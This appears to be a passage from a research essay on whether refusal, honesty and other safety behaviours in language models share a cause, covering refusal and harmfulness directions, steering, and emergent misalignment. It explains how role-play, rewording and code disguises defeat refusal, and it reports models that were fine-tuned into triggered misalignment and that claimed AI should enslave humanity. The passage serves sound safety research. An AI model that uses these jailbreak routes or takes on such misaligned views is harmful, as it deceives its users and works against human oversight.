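Researchers can also look for a shared cause inside a model. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers subtract the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for prompts the model should refuse, which gives a direction in the space of activations. They can then push the activations along this direction, a method called steering, and see how the model's behaviour changes. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal.

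Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some refusals involved harmful requests, and others questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Most values were between 0.4 and 0.6.

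Much as in the one-factor model, if each direction combines a shared component with one of its own, the cosine between two directions is the product of their weights on the shared component. A typical cosine of 0.5 then gives each direction a weight of √0.5, or about 0.71. But Joad and colleagues subtracted the same pool of harmless prompts for ten of the 11 directions, which by itself makes the directions more alike.

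Steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect. Models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. But when the researchers suppressed the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for refusal on other grounds, so the directions weren't interchangeable. Refusal seems to have a shared component and more specialised ones.

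Deciding to refuse is also different from recognising harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each. They added a question after each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction made the model refuse ordinary requests but mostly left its answer to the harm question at "No".

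In the comments on a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, so the refusal direction might not represent refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by producing the words that models use to refuse. This weakens the claim about what the refusal direction means, but not the evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things.

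In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in five model families and showed that jailbreaks exploit it in different ways. Asking a model to play a character left its recognition of harm intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Rewriting the request suppressed recognition, and disguising it as code suppressed both. Two models could therefore fail equally often on a jailbreak benchmark for different reasons, one because it doesn't recognize the harm and the other because it recognizes the harm but answers anyway. The first failure might well become rarer as capability improves, while the second seems to depend more on safety training.

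Chua and colleagues then trained models to link recognising harm with refusing. Averaged over four attacks, jailbreak success fell by a factor of about 4.7 in both of their main models, and over-refusal didn't increase. This fits their explanation of why jailbreaks work. However, the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so linking the two directions may not account for the whole drop.

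The number of directions also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly the same in the middle layers but diverge in the later ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

### When narrow harmful training spreads

The most striking evidence for a shared cause comes from training that makes models worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the altered model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to coding were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. One example was the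 claim that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The effect has exceptions that help explain it. The abstract of the first version, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only after a trigger, and those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. This fits a general mechanism better than a general trait of the model, which should not switch on and off with a trigger.

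*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence of such a mechanism. It found that harmful training in four unrelated domains acted through the same small set of directions, which already existed in the model and which the paper interprets as a persona. Blocking these directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and activating them in an unaltered model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Since the researchers could both prevent and produce the effect, the link is unlikely to be a coincidence.

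But the behaviours that get worse together don't necessarily recover together. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice and then steered it towards honesty in two ways:

| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Honesty on the MASK test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3% |
| After harmful training | 40.7% | 46.2% |
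| Steered towards honesty, first method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Steered towards honesty, second method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

More than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned even though honesty had risen well above its original level. If a single trait had fallen and then recovered, almost none of them should have been. Dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour have something in common, but they can also change separately.

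*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as broad but uneven. A model's activations before the harmful training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. A single trait could still produce this pattern if some questions depended on it more than others, just as tests can have different loadings on one factor.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a later reply, challenges the measurements. It cites work in which the size of the effect changed substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same outputs, and in which the usual tests didn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. Its own benchmark scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, along with capability, coherence and refusal, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. This design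 suits the question here better, because an average over all eight behaviours can rise when only two or three get worse.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, which can result even from further training on harmless data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effects of harmful training may spread because it acts on refusal signals that different types of harm share, whereas representations of harmfulness are more specific to each type. That might explain why a model starts to comply with every sort of harmful request, but it explains less well why a model would volunteer harmful opinions.

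Emergent misalignment is indirect evidence for a general robustness factor. The altered model misbehaves on ordinary questions, with no rewording or attack, so the change is in its behaviour rather than in how stable that behaviour is under disturbance. This does show that safety behaviours can share a cause, which is a reason to expect refusal, honesty and good advice to correlate across models, but not to expect any of them to correlate with robustness to typos.

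### Factors across models and mechanisms within one

A factor describes how models differ from one another, while a mechanism describes how one model works, and either can exist without the other. Suppose every model resisted both jailbreaks and injections through a single internal mechanism that was equally strong in all of them. Damaging it in one model would lower both scores, but the mechanism couldn't make the scores correlate across models, because it wouldn't vary. Now suppose the two kinds of resistance had entirely separate mechanisms, and some developers spent far more than others on training both. The scores would correlate strongly and a factor analysis would find one factor, but training a model for one kind of resistance wouldn't improve the other.

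In each of Joad and colleagues' models, for example, steering raised refusal and over-refusal together. Across Desai and colleagues' models, the two were linked much more loosely, with a correlation of −0.42 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Models probably also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which steering along a refusal direction does little to change.

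The same improvement in behaviour can also come from different internal changes. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B in two ways that reduced sycophancy about equally. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 62% of the time before training, and 73% or 74% afterwards. But training the model to match outputs pushed its activations for plain and cued prompts further apart, while training it to match activations kept them close together. If developers used a mixture of these methods, their models could score similarly on a common factor without sharing a mechanism.

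Most of these experiments also changed more than one thing. Guo and colleagues mixed in exercises to preserve capability, and Chua and colleagues added examples of refusals. When two scores rise after such training, the model may have learned two separate things instead of one. Betley and colleagues' security-class version is a good example of a control because it kept the same insecure code and changed only the reason for writing it.

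Finally, the experiments involved few models. Guo and colleagues used one, Joad and colleagues three, and Irpan and colleagues five. So few models can show that a shared mechanism is possible, but not that it explains the correlations in a panel of 50 or 100 models. To test whether it does, researchers would have to give many models from different families the same narrow training, with several runs of each, and check whether the scores they hadn't trained for rose in proportion to their loadings on the factor.
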